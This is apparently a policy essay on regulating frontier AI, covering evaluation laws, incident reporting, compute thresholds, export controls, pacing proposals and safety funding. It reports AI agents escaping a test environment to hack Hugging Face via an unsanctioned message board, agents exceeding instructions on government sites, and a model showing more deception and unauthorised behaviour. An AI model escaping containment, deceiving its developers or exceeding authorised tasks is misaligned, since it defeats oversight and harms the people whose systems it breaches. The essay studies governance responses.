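A national rule also has limited reach. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that companies based in the United States and China develop the majority of the most advanced models. A country can set conditions for selling a model within its borders, but this does little to control foreign open-weight models.

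### What developers must test

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework describing how it handles ten matters, including setting capability thresholds, choosing safeguards, using outside assessors, protecting model parameters from theft and managing the risk from internal use. It doesn't name any specific tests. Illinois borrowed much of this wording, as the bill text from its General Assembly shows.

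Developers know their own models best and can replace a test as soon as it becomes too easy, which would take longer with an official list. However, a company that picks its own tests can pick ones it expects to pass, and outsiders can't compare two companies that test different things. California's legislators wrote that "standardized" reporting was necessary because some developers' voluntary reports were inconsistent or insufficient. But they standardised only the list of topics, so a company can still cover every topic with weak tests.

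A regulator could instead specify the threat models and the minimum effort, and let developers choose the method. For example, it could require every developer to test whether a version of its model without safeguards can help with biological weapons, and to report how many hours experts spent on the tests. Such a rule would go out of date more slowly than a list of benchmarks, and the regulator could still see which companies had barely tried.

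### When the tests take place

Rules are easiest to enforce at release, because everyone can see it happen. In California, a developer must publish its transparency report "before, or concurrently with" making the model available to others. A company can therefore publish its risk assessment on the day of release, which leaves outsiders no time to object beforehand.

A model can cause serious harm before its release. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from the House of Commons to the British government, describes how the agents communicated through an unsanctioned message board. A rule that applied only at release would not have prevented this. The incident also shows that evaluations can be dangerous, so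 a testing requirement should cover how developers contain the models they test.

Companies also increasingly use unreleased models to develop the next ones. In a November letter to the Prime Minister, the UK's AI Security Institute said there was evidence that this was speeding up development (quoted in Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). If a model sabotaged this work, the damage could spread to its successors before any customer had used the original model.

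The laws are weaker on internal use than on release. In California a large developer sends the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of its internal risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Illinois also requires regular summaries, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). In Europe the position is unclear. The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) that some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers such testing.

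Developers can start testing even earlier, during training. A worrying result at that stage gives them time to improve their security before the model is finished. A good result is only weak evidence that the finished model will be safe, because later training and better tools may add abilities that the model lacked when it was tested. Developers therefore still need to test the finished model before they use it.

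The timing of evaluations matters most for open-weight models. A company that finds a problem in a model on its own servers can change or withdraw the model, but nobody can recall published parameters. When developers test a model before such a release, they should therefore assume that some users will remove the safeguards.

### Which result triggers which action

A rule can require stronger safeguards or a halt once a model reaches a capability threshold. To be useful, the rule must specify which test result counts as reaching the threshold, what the developer must then do, and by when. A hypothetical rule might read, "If novices using the model complete this laboratory task twice as often as novices using only the internet, the developer will not release it until outside testers have failed to get past its safeguards."

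The trigger should be set below the danger point, because models improve between tests. Suppose that a model scoring 40% on some test would be dangerous, that the developer tests every three months, and that scores have been rising by about 10 percentage points between tests. If the trigger were 40%, a dangerous model could go without proper safeguards for almost three months. A trigger at 30% would give the developer a chance to act in time, provided that progress didn't speed up.

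California lets each developer choose its own thresholds and actions, then legally requires it to follow the framework it publishes. The developer can change that framework without anyone's approval, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. A company under commercial pressure could therefore raise a threshold just as its newest model was about to cross it.

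No US state has set a limit on how much catastrophic risk is acceptable. SB 53 defines what counts as a catastrophe but lets each developer decide how likely a catastrophe must be before it holds back a model. The British committee argues that the government, accountable to Parliament, should make this decision. The committee is right in principle, since the public bears most of the risk. But a government would struggle to enforce a numerical limit when estimates of the risk are so uncertain, and it may have to base the limit on models' abilities and safeguards instead.

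### A release that testing stopped

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, confirmed this. The Wall Street Journal reported that the problems included more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

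This is good evidence that tests can change a decision, because holding back a flagship model is expensive. It is weaker evidence of how much the risk fell, since nobody knows what GPT-6.1 Astra would have done after release. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and the company's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that it scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. So the decision seems to have mainly prevented a decline in alignment rather than produced an improvement.

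OpenAI also set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision. California's law required the company to follow the standard if it was part of its published framework, but OpenAI could have waived a purely internal standard without telling anyone.

Yet Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face attack, and that executives had asked for faster testing. A legal requirement to evaluate models matters most in cases like this, when worried staff can't persuade the people in charge.

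### What developers disclose

Large developers in California must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. Publication lets researchers and competitors find mistakes. It also makes the company legally accountable for what it says, because California's SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading claims about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

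Publishing everything would be unwise, because a detailed account of how testers got a model to help with a pathogen would also help an attacker. SB 53 allows developers to remove material to protect public safety, national security, cybersecurity or trade secrets. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. The exception for trade secrets is the easiest to abuse, since a company can claim that almost any detail of its testing is commercially valuable. A regulator with the right to read the full version could check whether the removals were justified.

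Incident reports cover what goes wrong outside the planned tests. SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains access to a model's parameters, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

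The last kind excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. It is the only kind that doesn't require actual harm, so only it can cover a near miss.

If nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face attack, this definition would have required OpenAI to report it only if the agents had deceived the company and shown a materially higher catastrophic risk. A lawyer could argue either way about whether they had, and OpenAI would make the first judgement. It would be better to require a report whenever a model escapes a test environment or breaks into an outside system, whether or not it deceived anyone, because near misses are most of what there is to learn from before a catastrophe happens.

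Short deadlines for reporting incidents help the authorities warn others while an attack is under way, but the first report will often be incomplete. California allows 15 days for most incidents and lets developers amend their reports. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. The shorter deadline is better, because a model that has broken into one company's systems may have broken into another's within two weeks, and amendments can correct early mistakes.

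The public will learn little from the reports. California exempts them from its public records law, and from January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish only an anonymised annual summary. The state's system covers perhaps five to eight large developers, so the agency may have to leave out most of the useful details to keep a company's identity secret.

Some problems will be discovered only if an employee reports them. California protects certain employees who do this. Illinois also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting process, with monthly updates for the person who reported and quarterly summaries for directors. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that New York's law does not protect whistleblowers.

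### Who can demand access or stop a release

Most government testing still depends on the developer's consent. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes agreements made in May under which the US government tests models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The UK's AI Security Institute works on the same basis. Companies have a reason to cooperate, because government testers can find problems the companies missed. But a company can withdraw or delay access, and is most tempted to when it expects a bad result.

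Even if testers have a right of access, somebody has to decide what happens when they conclude that a model is too dangerous and the developer disagrees. The British committee points out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee any action in this situation. Under the American state laws the developer decides, while under the EU's AI Act the Commission can overrule the developer.

A government that wants the final decision on releases can require approval before each one, or it can allow releases by default and keep the power to stop them. If officials are slow or short of staff, an approval system delays safe models, while under a stop power a dangerous model can be released before they act. Approval makes more sense for open-weight models, since nobody can reverse their release. For a model that stays on the developer's servers, a stop power is probably enough, as long as officials receive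 the test results some weeks before the release.

The main argument against either power is that officials may use it badly. Trump defended self-policing by saying it is "very hard" for outsiders to get into such complex models. That difficulty is a reason to hire capable testers, which Britain has shown a government can do. A more serious worry is that a government could block a model for political reasons or to favour one company. A law can reduce this danger by limiting the power to named catastrophic risks, requiring written reasons and allowing a quick court appeal.

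### Ten gaps in the British system

The United Kingdom has one of the best-known testing institutes in the world and no law on frontier AI. *Guardrails for growth*, which the committee published on 18 November 2026, lists what is missing:

1. definitions of acceptable harm and risk;
2. a legal right of access to models;
3. independent checks on companies' safety claims;
4. adequate controls on training, internal use and containment;
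5. evidence of safety before release;
6. compulsory incident reporting;
7. a power to restrict or halt deployment;
8. adequate safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse;
9. adequate rules on liability and compensation;
10. adequate protection for whistleblowers.

The list is also a good way to judge other countries' laws. No jurisdiction has filled the first gap. SB 53 fills the sixth and part of the fourth, fifth and tenth, and Illinois adds the third from 2028. None of the American state laws fills the second or the seventh, which matter most when a company and a government disagree. The EU's AI Act fills both, though the Commission has had its powers for only four months.

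The committee doesn't think testing rules are enough by themselves, and also suggests a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, protections for people's digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention on AI safety. The clear advantage of a duty to prevent harm over a list of tests is that a company can't satisfy it by completing paperwork. But a court normally applies such a duty after the harm has happened, and no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed a million people. The duty would therefore work better alongside testing rules than in place of them.

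On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, set out new principles on AI safety. Byrne, who chairs the committee, says many of them were already in its report. Parliament would still have to legislate to give the AI Security Institute a right to see a model, because principles don't give it one.

### A federal rule in the United States

Unlike a state law, a federal law could draw on national agencies' classified knowledge about biological and nuclear weapons, which is needed to judge the most dangerous test results. A single national rule would also spare companies from reporting the same incident to three states on different timetables.

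The prospects for federal legislation are poor. Duball reports that Trump opposes it and that Congress is deadlocked. House Speaker Mike Johnson says new technology has already "rendered obsolete" the proposals in an earlier report by a House task force. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, Wheeler argues for rules that steer companies' decisions towards the public interest. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center goes further and calls for strong legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers. A class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack may show how much liability existing law provides.

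A weak federal law that replaced state AI laws would leave the public worse off than no federal law, and Congress has tried to override state laws before. All three states have prepared for a stronger federal law by letting developers follow an equivalent federal standard instead of the state's own. Illinois accepts only a federal standard whose audit requirements are at least as rigorous as its own.

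### Cost, delay and box-ticking

The state laws add little direct cost for the companies they cover, although critics of evaluation requirements often raise cost first. Most duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and the largest developers were already publishing safety frameworks. Under SB 53, companies can even use a model card, the document they usually publish with a new model, as the transparency report. But if companies have to do little that they weren't already doing, the laws can't have lowered the risk by much, though they may still stop companies from abandoning these practices later.

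A rule with real effects would have greater drawbacks, mainly because it would delay the benefits of safe models. The British committee replies that people will adopt AI faster if they trust it, and it quotes estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to the country's output. But those estimates don't show that safety rules would help bring about these gains. A better reply is to match the delay to the danger, with a quick check for most models and a long one only for those near a threshold.

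Rules can also go out of date. SB 53's compute threshold may soon cover too many models or miss dangerous ones, and the annual review produces only a recommendation, which the legislature can ignore. The European Commission can adjust its threshold without a new law, which is better for a number that will need frequent changes. Rules can be slow to start, too. Illinois will begin its audits 18 months after the governor signed the law, and several generations of models may appear in that time. The White House accord's auditors should be in place a year earlier, but a company can meet that deadline by signing a contract.

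The hardest objection to answer is that companies will learn to pass the tests without becoming safer. An Illinois auditor will check whether a developer complies with the law and its own framework, so a company with a lax framework could pass every year. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares AI auditors to accountants, who have a reputation to protect, and gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving Enron's accounts. But the threat to its reputation didn't stop Arthur Andersen from approving Enron's accounts in the first place.

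Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors under the accord. The question is fair, although Desai's company sells such audits and would gain from rules about who may carry them out. Two new California laws partly answer it. According to the Transparency Coalition, one sets up working groups to write standards for auditors, and the other creates a public register and bans unregistered firms from auditing AI.

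Even a well-qualified auditor can only report test results, and those results may not be reliable. A regulator can make it harder for developers to treat testing as a formality by repeating some tests without warning and adding tests that the developer hasn't seen. It can also ask each developer how often a test result has delayed, changed or stopped a release. If that has never happened after several years and many models, the developer's tests are probably too easy or its thresholds too high.

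## Controlling computing power and the pace of development

A testing rule takes effect once there is a model to test. Governments can act earlier by controlling computing power, or "compute", because training a frontier model requires a very large number of specialised chips.

### Why chips are easier to control than software

Training a model takes data, algorithms and chips. Anyone who obtains the data or algorithms can copy them at almost no cost, but chips are physical objects that inspectors can count and sellers can refuse to supply.

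AI chips come from very few companies. Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can build. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the fast memory that the chips need. A handful of governments acting together could therefore restrict most of the world's supply, although China is building up its own. Governments have much less control over chips already sold.

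### How to calculate training compute

The usual rule for estimating training compute is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model learns from. To process a token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and the training software performs about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Many frontier models use only some of their parameters for each token, so *N* counts only these "active" parameters.

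A model with 400 billion active parameters and 50 trillion training tokens needs

$$6 \times (4 \times 10^{11}) \times (5 \times 10^{13}) = 1.2 \times 10^{26} \text{ FLOP}$$

The training run would use just over 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the American state laws. An H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, so the run would need roughly 39,000 of them for three months.

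| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10²⁶ (US states)? | Above 10²⁵ (EU)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 400 billion | 50 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
| The example with less data | 400 billion | 40 trillion | 9.6 × 10²⁵ | No | Yes |
| Kimi K2, July 2025 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |

The second row shows how easily a developer near the line can avoid crossing it, probably with a small loss in quality. The third row is a real open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It was among the strongest of its time, and it falls well below both lines.

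Better training methods also let developers reach the same ability with less compute. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of skill at predicting text had halved about every eight months since 2012. If that rate continued, a developer could match the example model with 10²⁶ FLOP after about two months, 4.2 × 10²⁵ after a year and 1.5 × 10²⁵ after two years. The compute needed would fall below the European line within two and a half years.

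Progress may now be faster than that. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing.

Legislators therefore have to choose what a single threshold should cover. To keep covering the same level of ability, they would have to lower it every year and regulate more and more small developers. To keep covering only the frontier, they would have to raise it, because the largest training runs keep growing.

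### Abilities that don't come from a big training run

The 6*ND* rule describes pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, says that this second stage now, on balance, uses more compute than pretraining. Beam's developers pretrained the model on 6,144 chips for under four weeks, then ran reinforcement learning on about 10,500 chips of the same type for four weeks. A regulator who looked only at pretraining would have seen less than two fifths of the chip time.

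The extra training makes a large difference. According to Lorica, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of capability and o3 scored 149, largely because of reinforcement learning. California's law rightly counts reinforcement learning towards its threshold, although this makes the total harder for outsiders to estimate.

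Users can also improve a finished model's results by letting it work for longer. The UK's AI Security Institute found in early 2026 that models did up to 59% better on simulated cyberattacks when they could use 100 million tokens instead of 10 million. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter per token, so 100 million tokens from the example model would take 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. That is less than a millionth of its training compute, and a threshold for training compute would not count it.

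A developer can also save compute through distillation, which means training its own model on a stronger model's answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Chip controls do little to prevent this, so the stronger model's developer has to detect and block such accounts.

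Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can use it without having to train their own. They need only enough chips to run it, or to remove its safeguards with a little more training. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. Compute controls can therefore delay the spread of a dangerous ability, but they can't prevent it for long unless they also cover developers who publish their models' weights.

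### Reporting thresholds and customer checks

The mildest measure is to require developers to tell the government about large training runs. In the European Union, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that it will. President Biden introduced a similar requirement in the United States in 2023, at 10²⁶ FLOP, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Reporting gives officials some warning about all the routes to catastrophe, but it can lower the risk only if they have the staff and powers to respond.

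Cloud providers, which rent out chips, could also verify each customer's identity, ask what large orders are for and report suspicious ones, much as banks do. These checks could stop a criminal group or a company under sanctions from renting chips it can't buy. The US Commerce Department proposed such a rule for foreign customers in January 2024 but had not finalised it two years later.

A determined customer could evade the checks by using shell companies or splitting the work between several providers. The checks would also miss most people who want to misuse an existing open-weight model, because a rental of eight chips looks like thousands of legitimate ones.

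### Export controls and smuggling

Export controls are the strongest compute policy any government uses today. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to sell China the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Officials define the restricted chips by their performance, so Nvidia has designed weaker chips that stay just within the limits.

The policy has changed repeatedly. In April 2025 the government restricted one of these weaker chips, the H20, then eased the restriction that summer. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25% of the proceeds.

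Controls of this kind could lower the risk from Chinese models by delaying them. They don't directly reduce the risk from American models, which are currently the most capable. Indirectly, the controls could lower risk by extending the American lead and giving American companies time to be careful, or raise it by prompting China to invest more in its own chips and care less about cooperation.

Smuggling weakens export controls. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. If those 140,000 chips were all H100s in one place, they could carry out three training runs the size of the example at once. In December 2025 US prosecutors announced that they had broken up a network that exported, or tried to export, at least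 $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. A company can also rent chips in a third country instead of smuggling them, since the controls have mainly restricted sales.

### Checks built into chips

Chips would be harder to smuggle if their location could be verified. In one method, a trusted server sends the chip a coded question that only a chip with the right secret key can answer, and times the reply. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server, because even light could travel only that far and back in that time. A chip in Shanghai could not pass this test with a server in Singapore. A smuggler can't make the reply arrive sooner, so the main way to cheat is to extract the chip's key.

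Technology for checking the location of chips is fairly close to use. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built location software that customers could choose to install. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location checks for exported chips.

Engineers have also proposed chips that stop working unless the owner renews a licence, or that cannot join a cluster above a certain size. These functions could enforce a limit on training directly, but no manufacturer sells AI chips with them for that purpose. The functions would also give hackers a new target and put off buyers. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in the H20, though Nvidia denied building any. New functions would not affect the millions of chips already in use, so a government that wants them in five years needs to start now.

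### Caps and halts

A cap bans training runs above a certain size, or allows them only with permission. A halt bans all training of frontier models for some period. No country has imposed either, and no treaty requires one.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, published a draft treaty in November 2025. The treaty would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of the compute used for Kimi K2, and require monitoring of every cluster of more than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to reach the cap, so clusters too small to be monitored would be of little use for breaking it. With limits this strict, governments would have to register thousands of ordinary data centres.

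The best-known call for a halt was an open letter in March 2023, which asked developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, but none of the leading companies did. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause made little sense then, because researchers could not learn much from such weak models about how powerful ones go wrong. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thinks this has changed, and that an extra year or two of research on today's models could greatly reduce the danger.

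Caps and halts mainly address loss of control and automated AI research, since both become more dangerous as models improve. They do little to stop people from misusing existing models. How much they lower the risk depends on what developers and governments do with the extra time. If nobody produced better safeguards, a one-year halt would mostly delay the same danger by a year.

### How one country could check another

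States that agreed on a cap would not simply trust each other. Inspectors could check compliance in four steps:

1. Each state declares its large data centres, the chips in them and any training run above an agreed size.
2. Inspectors count the chips and compare the total with manufacturers' sales records.
3. They compare each site's electricity use with its declaration. The example run's 39,000 H100s would draw about 55 megawatts with cooling, as much as 45,000 American homes, and this is hard to hide.
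4. They visit sites and examine training records. They can also rerun a few randomly chosen parts of a declared run and see whether they get the same results.

The number of undeclared chips a state has limits how much training it can do in secret. A state with 39,000 undeclared H100s could complete about four training runs the size of the example in a year, while a state with 1,000 would need more than nine years for one. Inspectors would therefore have to find large hidden stocks but could tolerate small ones.

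Reinforcement learning makes training harder to detect. Much of it consists of running the model on practice tasks, which from outside looks like serving customers. A state could claim that a data centre was answering people's questions when it was training the next model.

Current agreements fall far short of this. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in September to share information on AI dangers and coordinate on safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomes a new hotline between the two countries for reporting incidents. A hotline may help in an emergency, but it doesn't let either country check how many chips the other has.

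Perfect inspection could prove that states had obeyed a cap on training compute, but not that the risk had fallen. Suppose two states limit each training run to 10²⁶ FLOP and both comply for two years. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps halving every eight months, the best model allowed at the end will be as capable as one that would have taken 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the start. The risk could rise despite full compliance. The cap might still have helped, since models might have been more dangerous without it, but inspection can't show whether it did. A treaty should therefore let its members lower the cap as training methods improve, and require them to evaluate the models that stay under it.

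### Amodei's plan for pacing

In 2026 the leaders of the largest AI companies began to say publicly that development was going too fast. They used the word "pacing", which covers anything from a delayed release to a partial pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) calls the term relatively anodyne. The frontier companies signed a joint letter on the subject, but Axios pointed out in August that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping.

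Amodei's September essay gives two reasons for slowing down. One is that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because models now help to build their successors. The other is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The attack did little damage, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable and similarly misaligned group of agents could take over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Amodei bases this on judgement, not a risk model, and doesn't give a probability.

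The plan has three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access, similar to an employee's, so they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Banks in some countries already have supervisors on site.
2. **Coordination between democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They would need governments' help, presumably because competition law restricts what rivals may agree among themselves.
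3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone and has since begun working with embedded evaluators. This is the most useful part of the plan so far, because every later promise to slow down depends on someone being able to check whether a company is keeping it. The slowdown itself would come in the second step, which doesn't yet specify a number.

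In November Amodei turned the plan into an outline for legislation with five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, "speed limits" to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing frontier development as a whole. He still calls a complete stop "infeasible and undesirable".

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse but asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed slowing it. A limit on everyone's progress would tend to protect whoever was ahead. This is a good reason for governments, rather than the leading company, to set the limits, but not a reason to reject the idea.

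### Perplexity as a yardstick

Companies that agree to slow down need some way of measuring how far they have got. On 22 November Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text that it hasn't seen. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of one half every time, its perplexity is 2, and a perfect predictor would score 1. Researchers usually work with the logarithm, called the loss:

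$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_t$$

Here *p* is the probability that the model gave to each token that came next, and *n* is the number of tokens. A lower score is better. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and that OpenAI's latest models score less than 0.8. Perplexity can't go below 1, so these figures must be on the logarithmic scale.

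Pachocki wants developers to promise not to pass certain limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", until they understand their models' behaviour and can monitor it better. Perplexity limits improve on compute thresholds by taking account of better algorithms. If a developer finds a way to train the same model with half the compute, the model's perplexity doesn't change.

On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, called for limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, as part of a broader proposal. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that developers would agree on the limits and would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and as people's own abilities grew. The first limit would depend on whether people can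 still monitor what models do. But the proposal doesn't specify where that limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but raised three objections to loss as the basis for a limit:

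- It misses much of what makes models capable, because it ignores reinforcement learning.
- It is easy to game.
- It would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

Lorica adds another of Anthropic's concerns, that developers held back by a limit on pretraining could spend the time finding better ways to train.

OpenAI's figures support the first objection. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that they show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025, including the models that learned to reason step by step.

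A company near a perplexity limit would want its model to look worse at prediction than it was, whereas companies normally want high scores on benchmarks. The company might game the measurement by choosing text that its model predicts badly. Even honest companies' scores are hard to compare, as Mowshowitz says, because they divide text into tokens differently and train on different data. A neutral body would need to hold a secret set of texts and measure every model in the same way.

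These objections are strong against a limit based on loss alone, but much weaker against Pachocki's proposal, which includes other measurements. A workable limit could set thresholds for loss, total compute (including reinforcement learning), and performance on tests of dangerous abilities, and apply once a model reached any one of them. That would make it harder for developers to stay under the limit by shifting effort from one kind of training to another.

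### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI is the only company in these debates that has publicly stopped some of its frontier training for safety reasons, and it did so twice in 2026.

The first pause followed the Hugging Face attack in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, gives early evidence that Astra might reach the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity as a second reason. The pause lasted two weeks and covered some frontier training, including part of Astra's. OpenAI says that during this time it improved the isolation of its training systems, expanded monitoring, and strengthened its alignment training and standards. It then resumed smaller work under stricter controls. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training as Astra Nears Critical Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning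 run was still on hold when the company made the announcement.

The second pause became public in late September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions on US government websites. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October and links it to a research model that had gained limited internet access. OpenAI had said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to Condon. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

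While the second pause was under way, OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra. According to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), the company said the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, which had to be balanced against unauthorised behaviour. On the same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Such a rule would make a pause the default when evidence of safety was missing, rather than an emergency measure after something had gone wrong.

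The pauses show that a leading company can stop work and survive, though OpenAI says the second one had "a real competitive cost". Both were short, one about two weeks and the other eleven days, and OpenAI itself set the conditions for ending them. The delays were too brief to matter much, so any lasting reduction in risk comes from the changes to OpenAI's training systems. A company could probably make some of these changes without pausing, but rebuilding a training system is easier when nobody is using it.

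### The case against slowing down

Slowing AI delays its benefits as well as its dangers. Amodei wants to slow down, but he believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and he mentions a father who died of an illness that became curable a few years later. If that forecast is even partly right, a general delay of one year would mean many deaths that could have been prevented. This is a strong argument for limiting any slowdown to the most dangerous kinds of training and not restricting medical uses of existing models.

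The argument with the most political force is competition with China. According to Condon, Trump told reporters in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that others wanted to stop its progress because it was so far ahead. Amodei shares part of this worry and argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, which is why the plan combines pacing with export controls.

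A lead also lets a country slow down without falling behind. If American companies were eight months ahead, they could spend four months on safety and still be four months ahead, provided China didn't speed up. But nobody knows exactly how large the lead is, and distillation, theft and smuggling all shorten it. A slowdown is safer if companies protect their models' parameters at the same time. If both countries slowed down, they could keep their relative positions, but each would need to verify what the other was doing, and they have barely started on that.

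A halt on training could also be followed by a sudden jump in ability. Companies might keep buying chips and improving their algorithms during the halt, then train a far more capable model as soon as training was allowed again. The jump could be larger than any that would have happened without the halt, with less chance to learn from the models in between. Governments could reduce this danger by lifting the restriction in stages, with evaluations at each stage.

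Officials could abuse strict compute controls, just as they could abuse a power to block releases, and a treaty like the one proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would need intrusive inspections for decades. Reporting rules and location checks carry much less of this danger and would be useful even if governments never adopted a cap. They also take years to put in place, so a government that may want a cap later has good reason to start with them.

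## Paying for safety research

Philanthropic funding for research into better safeguards and tests has grown very fast since 2024, but developers reveal too little about their own spending for anyone to work out a global total.

### Who pays, and how much

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) has a detailed list of philanthropic funders. Manifund runs a website for grants and is one of the smaller funders itself. The table shows its figures from 1 November 2026, with the total in the last row.

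| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | Unknown | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | None | $45 million |
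| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million | $40 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| Four smaller funders | $7 million | $33 million |
| **Total** | **$566 million** | **$1.85 billion** |

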